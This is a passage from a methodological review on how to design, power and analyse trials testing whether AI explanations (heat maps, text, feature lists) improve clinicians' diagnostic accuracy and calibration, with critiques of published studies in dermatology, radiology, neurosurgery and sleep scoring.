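The physicians' result is promising but uncertain. The P value published for the correlation of 0.494 implies about 26 data points, presumably one per physician, and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.74. The comparison with no AI measures the effect of the whole system, not of the explanation alone. A correlation also ignores the level of confidence, so it could be perfect even if every physician were 40 points too confident.

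The order of presentation had no detectable effect on final accuracy. Lay people who judged first ended 0.5 points higher than those who saw the AI's answer first (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.6), and physicians who judged first ended 2.0 points lower (−9.1 to 5.0).

Whether the AI's answer came first may still have affected deference. The "deferential" label is fairer in this comparison because random assignment makes skill equal on average. Xu and colleagues tested each display separately and found no significant difference, but among lay people the deferential share was higher for all four displays when the AI's answer came first. Averaging the published estimates gives a difference of about 9 points for lay people, with a confidence interval from roughly 4 to 15, and about 8 points for physicians, from −1 to 17. The researchers call this "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit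 to a diagnosis first. That description is reasonable for the lay results, but the physician results are only suggestive.

### Recruiting the people who will use the tool

Lay people and students are easier to recruit than physicians, but they can't replace them in a trial meant to inform clinical practice. A developer who had tested the four displays only on lay people would have chosen written reasons, the display with the smallest gain among physicians. Students can help in a pilot by finding confusing instructions or broken software, but the trial itself should recruit the kind of clinician the tool is meant for, such as family doctors.

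Investigators should confirm that participants are who they claim to be. The regression for physicians by Xu and colleagues includes an "under 18" age category, so at least one participant counted as a physician reported being under 18. That participant may have clicked the wrong option, but checking a licence number or hospital email address would show whether they were a physician.

Investigators should also report how they recruited participants. Gaube and colleagues emailed hospitals, asked residency coordinators to pass on the link, and offered a raffle as compensation. Clinicians who volunteer for a study of AI may like AI more than their colleagues do. If invitations go to a known list, investigators can at least report what share accepted. Recruitment is also often slow. Gaube and colleagues planned for 128 physicians in each group and fell short in both.

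Researchers should define expertise before recruitment starts. Specialty is a good first measure, and the number of similar cases a clinician handles each month is a useful second. A short set of unaided cases at the start of the trial measures clinicians' skill more directly, without relying on their self-assessment.

### Stratifying by expertise

Investigators should then randomise experts and non-experts separately (stratified randomisation). Suppose a trial has 20 radiologists who score 90% and 20 emergency physicians who score 70%. If investigators randomise all 40 together into two arms of 20, about one trial in nine will have at least 13 radiologists in one arm. With a 13–7 split, the first arm would score 83% and the second 77%, a six-point difference even if the explanation had no effect. Randomising each specialty separately puts ten radiologists and ten emergency physicians in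 each arm.

A small trial can stratify on only one or two characteristics before the groups become too small to balance. Expertise should usually come first.

### Training and prior attitudes

Clinicians in the same arm should get the same training, whatever their expertise. If radiologists skip the lesson on heat maps because they feel they don't need it, a difference between them and emergency physicians could come from the lesson rather than from expertise. A few practice cases and a short quiz will show whether participants can read the display. Without this check, researchers may conclude that explanations don't help non-experts when the non-experts didn't understand the colours.

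Investigators should ask about attitudes to AI before the first case. Xu and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the AI and found it reliable after they had viewed the images, then adjusted the accuracy results for their answers. Adjusting for answers collected this late, like adjusting for reading time, can remove part of the explanation's effect.

Clinicians' attitudes to AI and their knowledge of it are also worth recording separately. In the X-ray study, physicians with a more positive attitude to AI rated the advice more highly but were no more accurate. Physicians who said they knew more about AI were more accurate, though radiologists also reported more knowledge of AI than other physicians.

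### Attention checks and exclusions

People in online studies sometimes click through without reading. Attention checks identify them with items that anyone who reads them can get right, such as an instruction to select a particular option. Xu and colleagues included such checks and removed answers from people who averaged less than 10 seconds or more than 5 minutes per image, but they don't report how many people they excluded from each arm.

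Excluding clinicians who fall below a minimum reading time can bias a comparison, because explanations take time to read. Suppose hurried clinicians spend 8 seconds on an image in the answer-only arm and 12 seconds in the explanation arm. A 10-second minimum would remove them only from the answer-only arm. That arm would then have a larger share of careful clinicians, making the explanation look less useful than it is.

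It is safest to use the same attention checks in every arm and to place them before randomisation where possible. Investigators should write the exclusion rules in advance, report how many participants they excluded from each arm and why, and repeat the analysis with everyone included.

Cases need the same care. Gaube and colleagues had to drop two of their eight X-rays because of problems that a pilot could have caught. One X-ray was normal, so an arrow had nothing to point to, and the other lost its annotations because of a technical fault.

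### Keeping other AI out of online studies

An online participant can show an image to a chatbot and ask for a diagnosis. In the unaided arm, this makes the trial's AI look less useful than it is. In the answer-only arm, a participant can ask the chatbot why the AI's diagnosis might be right. This provides an explanation that the trial meant to withhold, so the effect of explanations looks smaller than it is.

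Xu and colleagues describe no measure against cheating, and an average of up to five minutes per image leaves plenty of time for it. The physicians' low unaided scores suggest that few of them cheated. This evidence gets weaker as chatbots improve, and it isn't available when unaided clinicians do well.

Supervised sessions, in person or by video call, are the strongest protection against participants using other tools. When these cost too much, investigators can record how often participants leave the study window, use images that aren't available online, and ask participants at the end whether they used other tools, promising that the answer won't affect their payment. They should apply the same rules in every arm and report how many participants said yes.

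### Planning subgroup tests

If investigators expect an explanation to work differently for experts and non-experts, they should say so in the trial's registration. The plan should define the groups, name the outcome and state the comparison:

difference due to expertise = effect of the explanation in non-experts − effect of the explanation in experts

Testing each group separately is not enough, as the X-ray study shows. If the explanation adds six points for emergency physicians and one point for radiologists, the result to report is the five-point difference with its confidence interval. Estimating that difference precisely takes a much larger trial than estimating the average effect, and the analysis must also allow for differences in skill within each group.

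Investigators should plan only a few subgroup comparisons. If an explanation works equally well for everyone, ten independent subgroup tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, have a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" difference. Results from unplanned subgroups can suggest a question for the next trial, but they are a poor basis for deciding which clinicians should see explanations.

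## How many clinicians and cases are needed, and how are the data analysed?

If 60 clinicians each diagnose 20 cases, a trial collects 1,200 answers, but they are not independent, because answers from the same clinician resemble each other, and so do answers to the same case. Ignoring this makes confidence intervals too narrow and P values too small.

### Answers cluster by clinician and by case

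A skilled radiologist gets most of her cases right, so her twentieth answer adds less information about radiologists in general than another radiologist's first answer. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures how much answers from the same clinician resemble each other. (In the crossover formula, *ρ* was the correlation between a clinician's scores in the two conditions.) The intraclass correlation is 0 if all clinicians have the same chance of a correct answer, and 1 if each clinician is either right on every case or wrong on every case. When average accuracy is 85%, an intraclass correlation of 0.1 means that clinicians' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 11 points.

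If each clinician answers *m* cases, clustering multiplies the variance of the average by

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

*Interpretable Bayesian Modeling for Multireader Multicase Studies* (Jacobs, Steffen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same factor to describe how much readers' scores vary beyond chance. With 20 cases and a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the 1,200 answers carry about as much information as 414 independent ones.

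Nicolson and colleagues appear to have ignored clustering when they tested whether clinicians' confidence rose in the foetal-age study. They report a P value far below 0.001, from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for the rise from 3.18 to 3.33 after clinicians saw the AI's answer. But with ten clinicians, that test can't produce a P value below about 0.002, even if all ten become more confident, so the calculation must have treated the 650 ratings in each stage as if they came from 650 people. The P value of 0.014 for the further rise after the explanation probably has the same flaw, so the evidence that the explanation raised confidence is weaker than it looks.

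Clustering by case is easier to overlook. If 25 of 30 clinicians accept a wrong AI diagnosis because the heat map for that X-ray looks convincing, their errors are strong evidence about that X-ray but weak evidence about heat maps in general. If the analysis allows only for differences between clinicians, its conclusions apply to new clinicians reading the same 20 cases, but not to new cases.

### A worked example

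Suppose a trial has 30 clinicians in an answer-only arm and 30 in an explanation arm. Each clinician decides whether 20 moles are melanomas, and the AI is right on 16 of them and wrong on four. In the answer-only arm, clinicians are correct on 85% of the cases the AI gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. The smallest difference that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √[2 × *p*(1 − *p*) × design effect / (*k* × *m*)]

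where *p* is the accuracy in the answer-only arm, *k* is the number of clinicians per arm and *m* is the number of cases of that kind per clinician. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% power.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per clinician | 16 | 4 |
| Answers per arm | 480 | 120 |
| Design effect (*ρ* = 0.1) | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Equivalent number of independent answers per arm | 192 | 92 |
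| Accuracy in the answer-only arm | 85% | 40% |
| Smallest detectable difference | 10 points | 20 points |

This trial would be larger than many published ones, yet it could easily fail to detect the benefit of an explanation that helped clinicians catch an extra 15% of the AI's errors. It would have almost no chance of detecting a gain as small as the 2.8 points in the melanoma eye-tracking study.

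The same formula shows what a larger trial would gain.

| Design | Smallest detectable difference, AI right | Smallest detectable difference, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30 clinicians per arm, 16 right and 4 wrong answers | 10.2 points | 20.2 points |
| 60 clinicians per arm, same cases | 7.2 | 14.3 |
| 30 clinicians per arm, 32 right and 8 wrong | 9.2 | 16.3 |
| 30 clinicians per arm, 12 right and 8 wrong | 10.8 | 16.3 |
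| 30 clinicians per arm, unlimited cases of both kinds | 8.2 | 11.2 |

Doubling the clinicians and doubling the cases both produce 2,400 answers, but doubling the clinicians helps more. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* reaches the same conclusion about psychology experiments, where adding people raises power more than adding trials per person. Extra cases make the estimate for each clinician more precise, but the uncertainty from differences between clinicians remains even with unlimited cases.

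Replacing four of the right answers with wrong ones is the easiest improvement. It helps as much on wrong-answer cases as doubling the whole case set, takes no extra time, and reduces precision on right-answer cases by 0.6 points. But clinicians may become suspicious of an AI that errs so often. The FDA also recommends against adding cases to a study because of how the device performs on them, so a company that plans to submit such a trial should discuss it with the agency first.

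### The example ignores variation between cases

Both arms in this trial read the same cases, so differences in case difficulty mostly cancel out. But the explanations' effect may also vary from case to case, exposing one AI error and making another look convincing, and this variation doesn't cancel out.

Suppose the explanation's true effect varies across AI errors with a standard deviation of ten points. If every clinician sees the same four errors, the average effect on those four will typically differ from the average over all errors by five points (10 divided by the square root of 4). The smallest detectable difference on wrong-answer cases then rises from 20 points to about 25. Recruiting more clinicians cannot bring it below 14 points, because they would all see the same four errors.

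Drawing each clinician's four AI errors from a pool of 24 largely solves this problem. The smallest detectable difference falls to about 21 points, and the floor drops from 14 points to about six. Clinicians don't have to read more cases, but investigators have to find more AI errors and establish the true diagnosis for each.

### Methods from radiology

Radiology researchers face the same problem when they compare two kinds of scan. They solve it with multi-reader multi-case analysis, a family of methods for studies in which several clinicians read a shared set of cases. The FDA tutorial *Reader Study Designs and Analysis* (Gallas, 2022) explains that these methods account for variation among readers and among cases, and for the correlations this creates, so that the results generalise to the wider populations of readers and cases. It also points investigators to iMRMC, a program for this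 kind of study.

The FDA recommends a multi-reader multi-case design for software that marks suspicious areas on scans. It asks companies to justify the numbers of readers and cases separately, on statistical and clinical grounds. Confidence intervals should reflect variation among readers and among cases, as well as uncertainty in the reference standard where that matters. The guidance doesn't formally cover software that gives a diagnosis, but the same statistical reasoning applies.

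The Obuchowski–Rockette method is one of the most widely used. Investigators first calculate one score for each clinician in each condition, such as the area under the ROC curve, and then fit the model

score of clinician *j* in condition *i* = *μ* + *τ*ᵢ + *R*ⱼ + (*τR*)ᵢⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *μ* is the average score, *τ*ᵢ is the effect of the condition and *R*ⱼ is the clinician's general skill. The term (*τR*)ᵢⱼ is how much more or less this clinician gains from the condition than others do, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is the error from using a limited set of cases.

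Those errors are correlated, because an easy set of cases raises everyone's score, but an ordinary analysis of variance would treat them as independent. The method therefore estimates how strongly the errors correlate for the same clinician in different conditions, for different clinicians in the same condition, and for different clinicians in different conditions. The jackknife is one way to do this. It recalculates every score with one case left out at a time and measures how the scores change together.

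Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, use existing data to calculate how many clinicians and cases a new study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in the area under the ROC curve. The data come from five radiologists who looked for tears in the wall of the aorta on two kinds of MRI display. Each radiologist read 114 patients' scans in both formats.

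| Radiologists, each reading every case in both conditions | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2,000 |
| 5 | 213 |
| 6 | 170 |
| 8 | 134 |

A study with only three radiologists cannot realistically make up for the small number by collecting more cases. Adding a sixth radiologist to a team of five reduces the number of cases needed from 213 to 170. If investigators want to know only how the two displays compare for their own five radiologists, they need 126 cases instead of 213. Hillis and Schartz consider this narrower conclusion a reasonable first step when a study has fewer than four readers, as long as the paper states which population the conclusion covers. A hospital choosing a display for its whole staff needs a conclusion that applies beyond the radiologists in the study.

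Eight radiologists who each read 134 cases in both conditions give the same power as 20 radiologists split into two parallel groups of ten, with each radiologist reading 135 cases. Investigators may still need parallel groups if they worry that explanations will change how clinicians read later cases. Using the same clinicians in both conditions also adds a delay, because the FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions in which clinicians read the same cases.

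All these calculations depend on how much clinicians differ in their response, which is best estimated from a pilot study or a similar earlier trial. Investigators who have neither can estimate it from the range of true effects they expect. If the effect of an explanation lies between a two-point loss and an eight-point gain for 95% of clinicians, the variance of (*τR*)ᵢⱼ is about 0.00033. Obuchowski and Hillis, in *Sample size tables for computer-aided detection studies*, provide tables but recommend them only for checking whether a study is feasible, before a full calculation with pilot data. *MRMCsamplesize*, a free software package, also works without pilot data. It assumes that every clinician reads every case in both conditions, so the sample sizes it gives are too small for trials with parallel groups.

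These methods suit studies with few readers and many cases. Jacobs and colleagues note that reader studies rarely have more than ten readers. Trials of explanations often have many readers and few cases, as in the trial where 76 dermatologists judged 16 images each. An area under the curve from 16 images is very rough, and a single score per clinician doesn't separately measure how they performed when the AI was wrong.

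### A model for single answers

A mixed-effects logistic model analyses each answer separately:

logit(probability of outcome) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × explanation + *β*₂ × AI right + *β*₃ × (explanation × AI right) + clinician effect + case effect

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]. "Explanation" is 1 in the explanation arm and 0 in the answer-only arm, and "AI right" is 1 when the AI's answer is correct and 0 when it isn't. The clinician effect raises or lowers the logit for all of one clinician's answers, and the case effect does the same for all answers to one case. The model accounts for clustering by treating both effects as random draws from normal distributions.

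The outcome can be a correct diagnosis or agreement with the AI, and the coefficients mean different things for each.

| Coefficient | If the outcome is a correct diagnosis | If the outcome is agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| *β*₀ | Clinicians' accuracy when the AI is wrong, without an explanation | How often they accept wrong answers, without an explanation |
| *β*₁ | Effect of the explanation on accuracy when the AI is wrong | Effect of the explanation on accepting wrong answers |
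| *β*₂ | How much more accurate clinicians are when the AI is right, without an explanation | How much more often they accept right answers than wrong ones, without an explanation |
| *β*₃ | How much more the explanation helps when the AI is right than when it is wrong | How much the explanation improves calibration |

The explanation's effect when the AI is right is *β*₁ + *β*₃ for either outcome.

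Investigators who confuse the two versions of *β*₃ can recommend the wrong display. In this invented example, clinicians choose between melanoma and a harmless mole, so rejecting a wrong AI answer always gives the right diagnosis. The example omits random effects to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Display | Correct when the AI is right | Correct when the AI is wrong | *β*₃ for correct diagnosis | *β*₃ for agreement |
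|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 85% | 40% | – | – |
| Feature list | 90% | 50% | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Fluent text | 90% | 30% | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The feature list helps clinicians accept more of the AI's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones, while the fluent text makes them accept more of both. But the fluent text will look far better if investigators use correct diagnosis as the outcome in the statistical model and treat the interaction between explanation type and AI correctness as a measure of calibration.

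If each case has one fixed AI answer, *β*₂ will include any difference in difficulty between the cases the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. This does not affect *β*₁ or *β*₃, because clinicians in both arms read the same cases.

The model above also assumes that the explanation shifts the log odds equally for every case of a given kind, and that right AI answers sway every clinician equally. Neither assumption is likely to hold. A fuller model lets the explanation's effect vary between cases and the effect of a right AI answer vary between clinicians. Leaving out this variation tends to make P values too small, but four wrong AI answers are too few to estimate how much an explanation's effect varies between errors, so the software may fail to find a solution. Investigators should decide in advance what they will do if this happens, and the FDA also asks for alternative procedures in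 the analysis plan.

A Bayesian analysis can help in small studies by combining the data with a prior, which describes the values considered plausible beforehand. Jacobs and colleagues propose such a model for individual answers, with an effect for each case and for each pairing of reader and case. An optimistic prior could make a useless explanation look helpful. Jacobs and colleagues set up informative, weakly informative and diffuse priors, and researchers testing explanations should likewise show how much their conclusion depends on the choice of prior.

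A trial can use different methods for different outcomes. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* describes a reader study that applied the Obuchowski–Rockette method to the area under the ROC curve, mixed models to accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, and a paired rank test to reading times. Whatever the method, clinicians reading the results need percentages as well as log odds, because few of them know whether a *β*₃ of 0.87 is large.

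### Why calibration needs a larger trial

An improvement in calibration is an interaction between the explanation and the AI's correctness, so estimating it means subtracting one uncertain difference from another:

change in gap = (change in agreement when the AI is right) − (change in agreement when the AI is wrong)

In the trial with 30 clinicians per arm, the smallest detectable change is about 23 points for this gap, if the two differences have independent errors, and about nine points for overall accuracy. Overall accuracy is easier to estimate because 80% of its weight falls on the right-answer cases, which are plentiful. The gap weights right-answer and wrong-answer cases equally, so most of its uncertainty comes from the four wrong-answer cases. Detecting a nine-point change in the gap would take about 185 clinicians per arm.

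That comparison makes calibration look slightly worse than it is. An explanation that makes clinicians 10 points more accurate on both kinds of case raises overall accuracy by 10 points but widens the gap by 20. A trial planned around accuracy will miss explanations that improve calibration without raising accuracy.

The 23-point figure also depends on how clinicians differ. If some simply follow the AI more than others do, part of that variation cancels out in the subtraction, and the figure could fall to about 18 points. If they differ mainly in diagnostic skill, the best clinicians will accept more of the AI's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones, and the figure could rise to about 26.

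By the same calculation, even the used-car experiment, with 120 people in each condition, could reliably detect only changes of about 12 points or more, so its results don't rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

These formulas are good enough for a first estimate, but investigators should simulate the trial to set the final sample size. They choose plausible values for the coefficients and for the variation between clinicians and cases, generate a few thousand simulated data sets, and analyse each with the planned model. The power is the share of data sets in which the planned test gives a significant result. Simulation can account for unequal numbers of right and wrong answers, dropouts and variation between cases together. Investigators can also use it to check whether the model can be fitted before they recruit any clinicians.

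Researchers should plan for the smallest effect that would matter to patients. Hillis and Schartz describe a practical routine in which researchers start from that effect, calculate how many readers and cases it requires, and revise the plan if they can't afford them. They caution against simply planning for the effect seen in a pilot, because the study will have too little power if the true effect is smaller but still worthwhile. If the budget allows only a trial that could detect an effect of 20 points, and nobody expects more than ten, the money would be better spent on a different study.

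### Paired data need paired tests

Having the same clinicians work with and without an explanation improves precision only if the analysis compares each clinician's results under the two conditions. An independent-samples test treats differences in skill between clinicians as noise.

The independent test that Nicolson and colleagues applied to the 1.4-day fall in error shows how much precision this can cost:

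| Test | Standard error | P value |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, as published | 2.5 days | 0.6 |
| Paired, from the published change for each clinician | 1.4 days | 0.35 |

The paired test cuts the standard error almost in half, as tripling the number of clinicians would, but the result is still not significant. The researchers also used independent tests for the changes in agreement, weight of advice and appropriate reliance, so those P values are probably too large as well. The P value for confidence is probably too small, so a reader who compares the P values might conclude that explanations affect only confidence.

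In a mixed model, the clinician effect accounts for most of the correlation created by pairing. If clinicians work in both conditions, the model should also include a separate explanation effect for each clinician, since some will gain more than others. If investigators randomise whole groups, such as everyone who attends the same session, the model should include a group effect too.

### "Not significant" does not mean "no effect"

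In the MRI data that Hillis and Schartz used, the two displays differed by 0.044 in the area under the ROC curve (P = 0.0517), with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.088. Reporting this as "no difference" would ignore most of the interval. Hillis and Schartz point out that if a difference of 0.08 would matter to patients, the study can't show whether the true difference is negligible or important. They recommend reporting the confidence interval, not only whether the result is significant. Calculating the study's power afterwards adds no information beyond the interval.

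Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians heat maps beside a biased model's predictions, and the confidence interval for the heat maps' benefit ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points. If it had run from −1 to 2 points, it would have been fair to conclude that the heat maps made no useful difference, and nobody would need to repeat the trial.

Comparing P values between groups or conditions is a related mistake. Nicolson and colleagues tested whether under-reliance was more common than over-reliance, once before clinicians saw the explanations and once after. Under-reliance was about 1.8 times as common before (P = 0.092) and about 1.9 times as common after (P = 0.014). The ratio barely changed, and the P value fell mainly because the clinicians differed less from each other after seeing the explanations. The drop in the P value is therefore not evidence that explanations pushed clinicians towards under-reliance.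 The correct analysis would calculate each clinician's change in the ratio and test whether the average change differs from zero.

### Showing that an explanation does no harm

Sometimes investigators want to show that an explanation makes little difference. A developer may include one because customers or regulators demand it, and need evidence that it doesn't make clinicians do worse. Finding no statistically significant harm isn't enough, because a tiny trial will almost never find any.

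Before a non-inferiority trial starts, investigators set a margin, the largest acceptable loss. The trial shows non-inferiority if the whole 95% confidence interval for the explanation's effect lies above minus the margin. With a margin of three points, an interval from −2 to 4 shows non-inferiority and an interval from −5 to 6 does not, even though neither effect is statistically significant. In an equivalence trial, investigators set a limit in each direction, and the whole confidence interval, usually 90%, has to lie between them.

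Showing non-inferiority often requires a large study. Hillis and Schartz give an example with a margin of 0.03 in the area under the ROC curve and a new test that is truly better by 0.02. The study needs as many readers and cases as one designed to detect a difference of 0.05, because the true difference is 0.05 above the non-inferiority limit of −0.03. If the two tests were equally good, that distance would be only 0.03, and the standard error would have to be 40% smaller.

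If the explanation in the worked example truly has no effect and the margin is five points, showing non-inferiority would take about 100 clinicians per arm for overall accuracy and about 490 per arm for accuracy on the four cases where the AI is wrong. Including more of these cases would reduce the number of clinicians needed for the second comparison. A persuasive explanation is most likely to do harm when the AI is wrong, so a developer who shows non-inferiority only on overall accuracy has left out the most important comparison.

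Investigators should base the margin on how the loss would affect patients. If clinicians use the AI on 1,000 melanomas a year, a five-percentage-point loss of sensitivity means 50 more missed melanomas, which few hospitals would accept in exchange for a heat map. Investigators should also check that clinicians looked at the explanation. If most ignored it, the two arms will give similar results and the explanation will meet the margin, regardless of its effect on clinicians who read it.

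### Several explanations, several chances of a false positive

Testing several types of explanation increases the risk of false positives, as testing several subgroups does. If a trial compares three types with the same answer-only arm and none of them works, the chance of at least one significant result can reach about 14%.

To apply Holm's method, a simple correction, investigators multiply the smallest of the three P values by three, the next by two and the largest by one, stopping at the first result that is not below 0.05. P values of 0.012, 0.030 and 0.20 become 0.036, 0.060 and 0.20, so only one explanation has a corrected value below 0.05. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, which compared two formats of explanation with GPT-4's standard output, the correction would double the P value for step-by-step reasoning from 0.040 to 0.080.

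With the correction, keeping 80% power for each of three explanations under the strictest threshold requires about a third more clinicians per arm than a single comparison would, and the trial has four arms instead of two. Testing the explanations in a smaller pilot and taking only the most promising one into the main trial is usually a better use of clinicians' time.

Testing more than one outcome also raises the chance of a false positive. If investigators will claim success when either accuracy or calibration improves, they need to correct for two tests. If they require both to improve, they need no correction, but the trial must be large enough to detect both improvements. They can also test in a fixed order, with accuracy first and calibration only if accuracy improves significantly. Each test then keeps the full 5% threshold, but the trial can't establish a benefit for an explanation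 that improves only calibration. The FDA treats subgroups similarly. A company may report results for each kind of patient without extra cases or corrections, but to claim a benefit in several subgroups, it needs enough cases to support each claim and a correction chosen in advance.

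## What have the trials so far found?

Reviews of AI explanations report mostly positive results, partly because they include studies that compare an explained AI with no AI at all. But most trials that compare the AI's answer with and without an explanation find differences in accuracy that could be due to chance, and trust doesn't consistently rise.

### Counting positive studies

Ud Din and colleagues classified the results of their 51 medical imaging studies by outcome. For each outcome, the table counts only the studies that measured it directly.

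| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in clinical work | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection against wrong AI answers | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Explanations appear to have improved decisions in 23 of 34 studies (68%). But the review includes studies that compare explained AI with either AI without an explanation or no AI. If 20 trials compare explained AI with no AI, and each has an 80% chance of detecting the benefit of the AI's answer, about 16 will report a positive result even if the explanation does nothing. Those results would still be counted as improvements due to explanations.

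Counting studies also gives each one equal weight, whatever its size. Of the 51 studies, 33 (65%) involved ten clinicians or fewer. In studies this small, a modest effect reaches statistical significance only when chance exaggerates it, so positive results tend to overstate the benefit.

Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias. A low-risk rating doesn't mean a study isolated the effect of explanations. One of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians about heat maps without testing their diagnoses. Three others examined whether clinicians' diagnoses changed, and none found that explanations improved them.

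The review gives a more optimistic assessment of explanations that make clinicians compare alternatives. In one study, 16 readers' accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar past cases. In another, ten clinicians were better at judging the AI and diagnosed more accurately when the display gave evidence for and against a diagnosis than when it gave a single prediction. These designs deserve larger trials, but the two studies included only 26 clinicians in total, too few to establish that the designs work better than heat maps.

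### What the reviews say about trust

Rosenbacke found ten studies of how explanations affect clinicians' trust. Trust rose in five and did not change in three, and in the other two the effect depended on the explanation. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias.

Some of the positive results are clinicians' opinions about explanations. One study asked 295 physicians in Taiwan whether explanations increased their trust in an AI. In another, 70% of the pathologists surveyed agreed that explanations had increased their trust. The clinicians may be right, but their answers don't show whether their trust became better calibrated.

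A study in the same review looked at chemotherapy prescriptions with 41 medical practitioners. They were more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations when they came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. Explanation A in the table of 100 moles had the same effect.

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, of which 57 measured trust. Most of the 57 relied on clinicians' self-reports, while 17 observed behaviour. Eleven of the 57 reported that trust matched the AI's competence or that clinicians relied on the AI appropriately. Only six of the 57 measured calibration, so at least five of the eleven reached that conclusion without measuring it.

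One of the eleven trials varied whether the AI's recommendations were correct. Clinicians scored a point for accepting a correct recommendation or rejecting an incorrect one, and they scored higher with explanations than without. This is close to the right test, but the rates of accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones also need to be reported separately.

Strong and colleagues classify 121 of the 140 studies (86%) as positive, but warn readers not to treat this as an estimate of how well AI works. The figure mixes accuracy with outcomes such as speed and user acceptance. They also cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that AI could improve clinicians' performance but that clinicians with AI seldom did better than both clinicians alone and AI alone.

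An explanation could help clinicians do better than either they or the AI would alone, by showing them when to overrule the AI. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that in the skin disease experiments by Xu and colleagues, the AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, while people did better when images contained atypical features or irrelevant objects. A display that warned clinicians about atypical features or irrelevant objects would give them a reason to trust their own judgement on those images.

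### Neurosurgeons grading brain tumours

Jin and colleagues' study of 35 neurosurgeons is one of the better direct comparisons. As Ud Din and colleagues describe it, each surgeon read 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, then with a heat map as well. The prediction raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points. Adding the heat map raised it by a further 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

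The review also reports that 31% of the decisions surgeons changed because of the heat map were changes for the worse. If the other 69% corrected mistakes, the heat map changed roughly 2% of all decisions. The surgeons made 875 decisions in each condition, so a gain of 0.8 points is seven extra correct answers. Every 100 changes would produce a net gain of 38 correct answers, so a gain of seven would take about 18 changes.

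On these figures, the heat map had little effect mainly because surgeons seldom acted on it. A heat map that changed more decisions might do more good or more harm. The order was also fixed, so the 0.8 points include any effect of looking a third time.

### More detail and lower accuracy in breast cancer diagnosis

In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians’ Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) report that explanations made clinicians less accurate. Their 28 participants, 17 of them radiologists, classified breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. Each participant judged ten images unaided and then ten in each of four rounds with AI, which gave more detail each round.

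| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | P value | Trust (5-point scale) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 73.6% | – | 3.03 | – |
| Probability of each diagnosis added | +0.5 points | 0.84 | −0.05 | 0.54 |
| Tumour location added | −7.3 points | 0.005 | +0.06 | 0.47 |
| Location shown at low and high confidence | −6.8 points | 0.009 | −0.15 | 0.07 |

The last three rows show changes from the answer-only round. The P values imply that showing the tumour's location lowered accuracy by between about 2 and 12 points. Trust did not clearly change in any round. Clinicians found the most detailed display harder to understand than the answer alone, and took longer to decide with it.

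The experiment can't establish that the explanations lowered accuracy, because every clinician went through the rounds in the same order and fatigue could account for some of the drop. The longer decision times are better evidence that the last display was hard to use, since people usually speed up as they repeat a task.

If the rounds used different images, the AI's errors are another possible cause. The AI was right 81% of the time in testing, so it could easily get nine images right in one round and seven in another. The researchers counted any agreement above neutral as acceptance of the AI's diagnosis, so one extra AI error in ten images could lower the clinicians' score by several points. If the rounds reused images, memory and practice would affect the results instead.

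Ud Din and colleagues rate this study at low risk of bias and describe its results as mostly negative. A trial that showed the same four displays in random order, with the same number of AI errors in each, would be a much stronger test.

### Transparent and opaque AI in sleep scoring

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* reports a large benefit from transparency, but the comparison has a similar flaw. Eight professional sleep scorers marked arousals, brief disruptions of sleep visible in recordings of brain activity. An AI suggested arousals either from the start or as a check after the scorers had finished by hand. In each case, scorers worked with an opaque version and a transparent version, which added confidence scores, the AI's decision threshold and the signals that had influenced each suggestion.

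When scorers used the AI as a check, performance was about 30% better with the transparent version. The researchers randomised the order of the four conditions for each scorer, which controls for practice and fatigue. But each condition used one patient's recording for all scorers, so everyone checked one patient with the transparent AI and a different patient with the opaque AI.

Differences between the two recordings could have affected the results. Over the full night, the AI found 95% of the arousals in the recording used for the transparent check and 85% in the one used for the opaque check. The arousals may also have been easier for people to see in one patient than in the other. Swapping the recordings for half of the scorers would have solved this problem without lengthening the study. Recruiting more scorers would not have solved it, because they would all have seen the same two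 patients.

The choice of reference standard also changed the results for AI assistance as a whole. The main standard was the labels that clinicians had given the recordings in routine care, with one expert per patient. The AI had been trained on labels from the same source. Scorers did significantly better with the AI than without it when judged against the main standard.

The researchers also built a consensus standard from the participants' own unaided scores and the routine labels. Against this standard, scorers had an average F1 score of 0.57 both with and without the AI. The F1 score combines the share of true arousals found with the share of marks that were correct. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.03 to 0.04.

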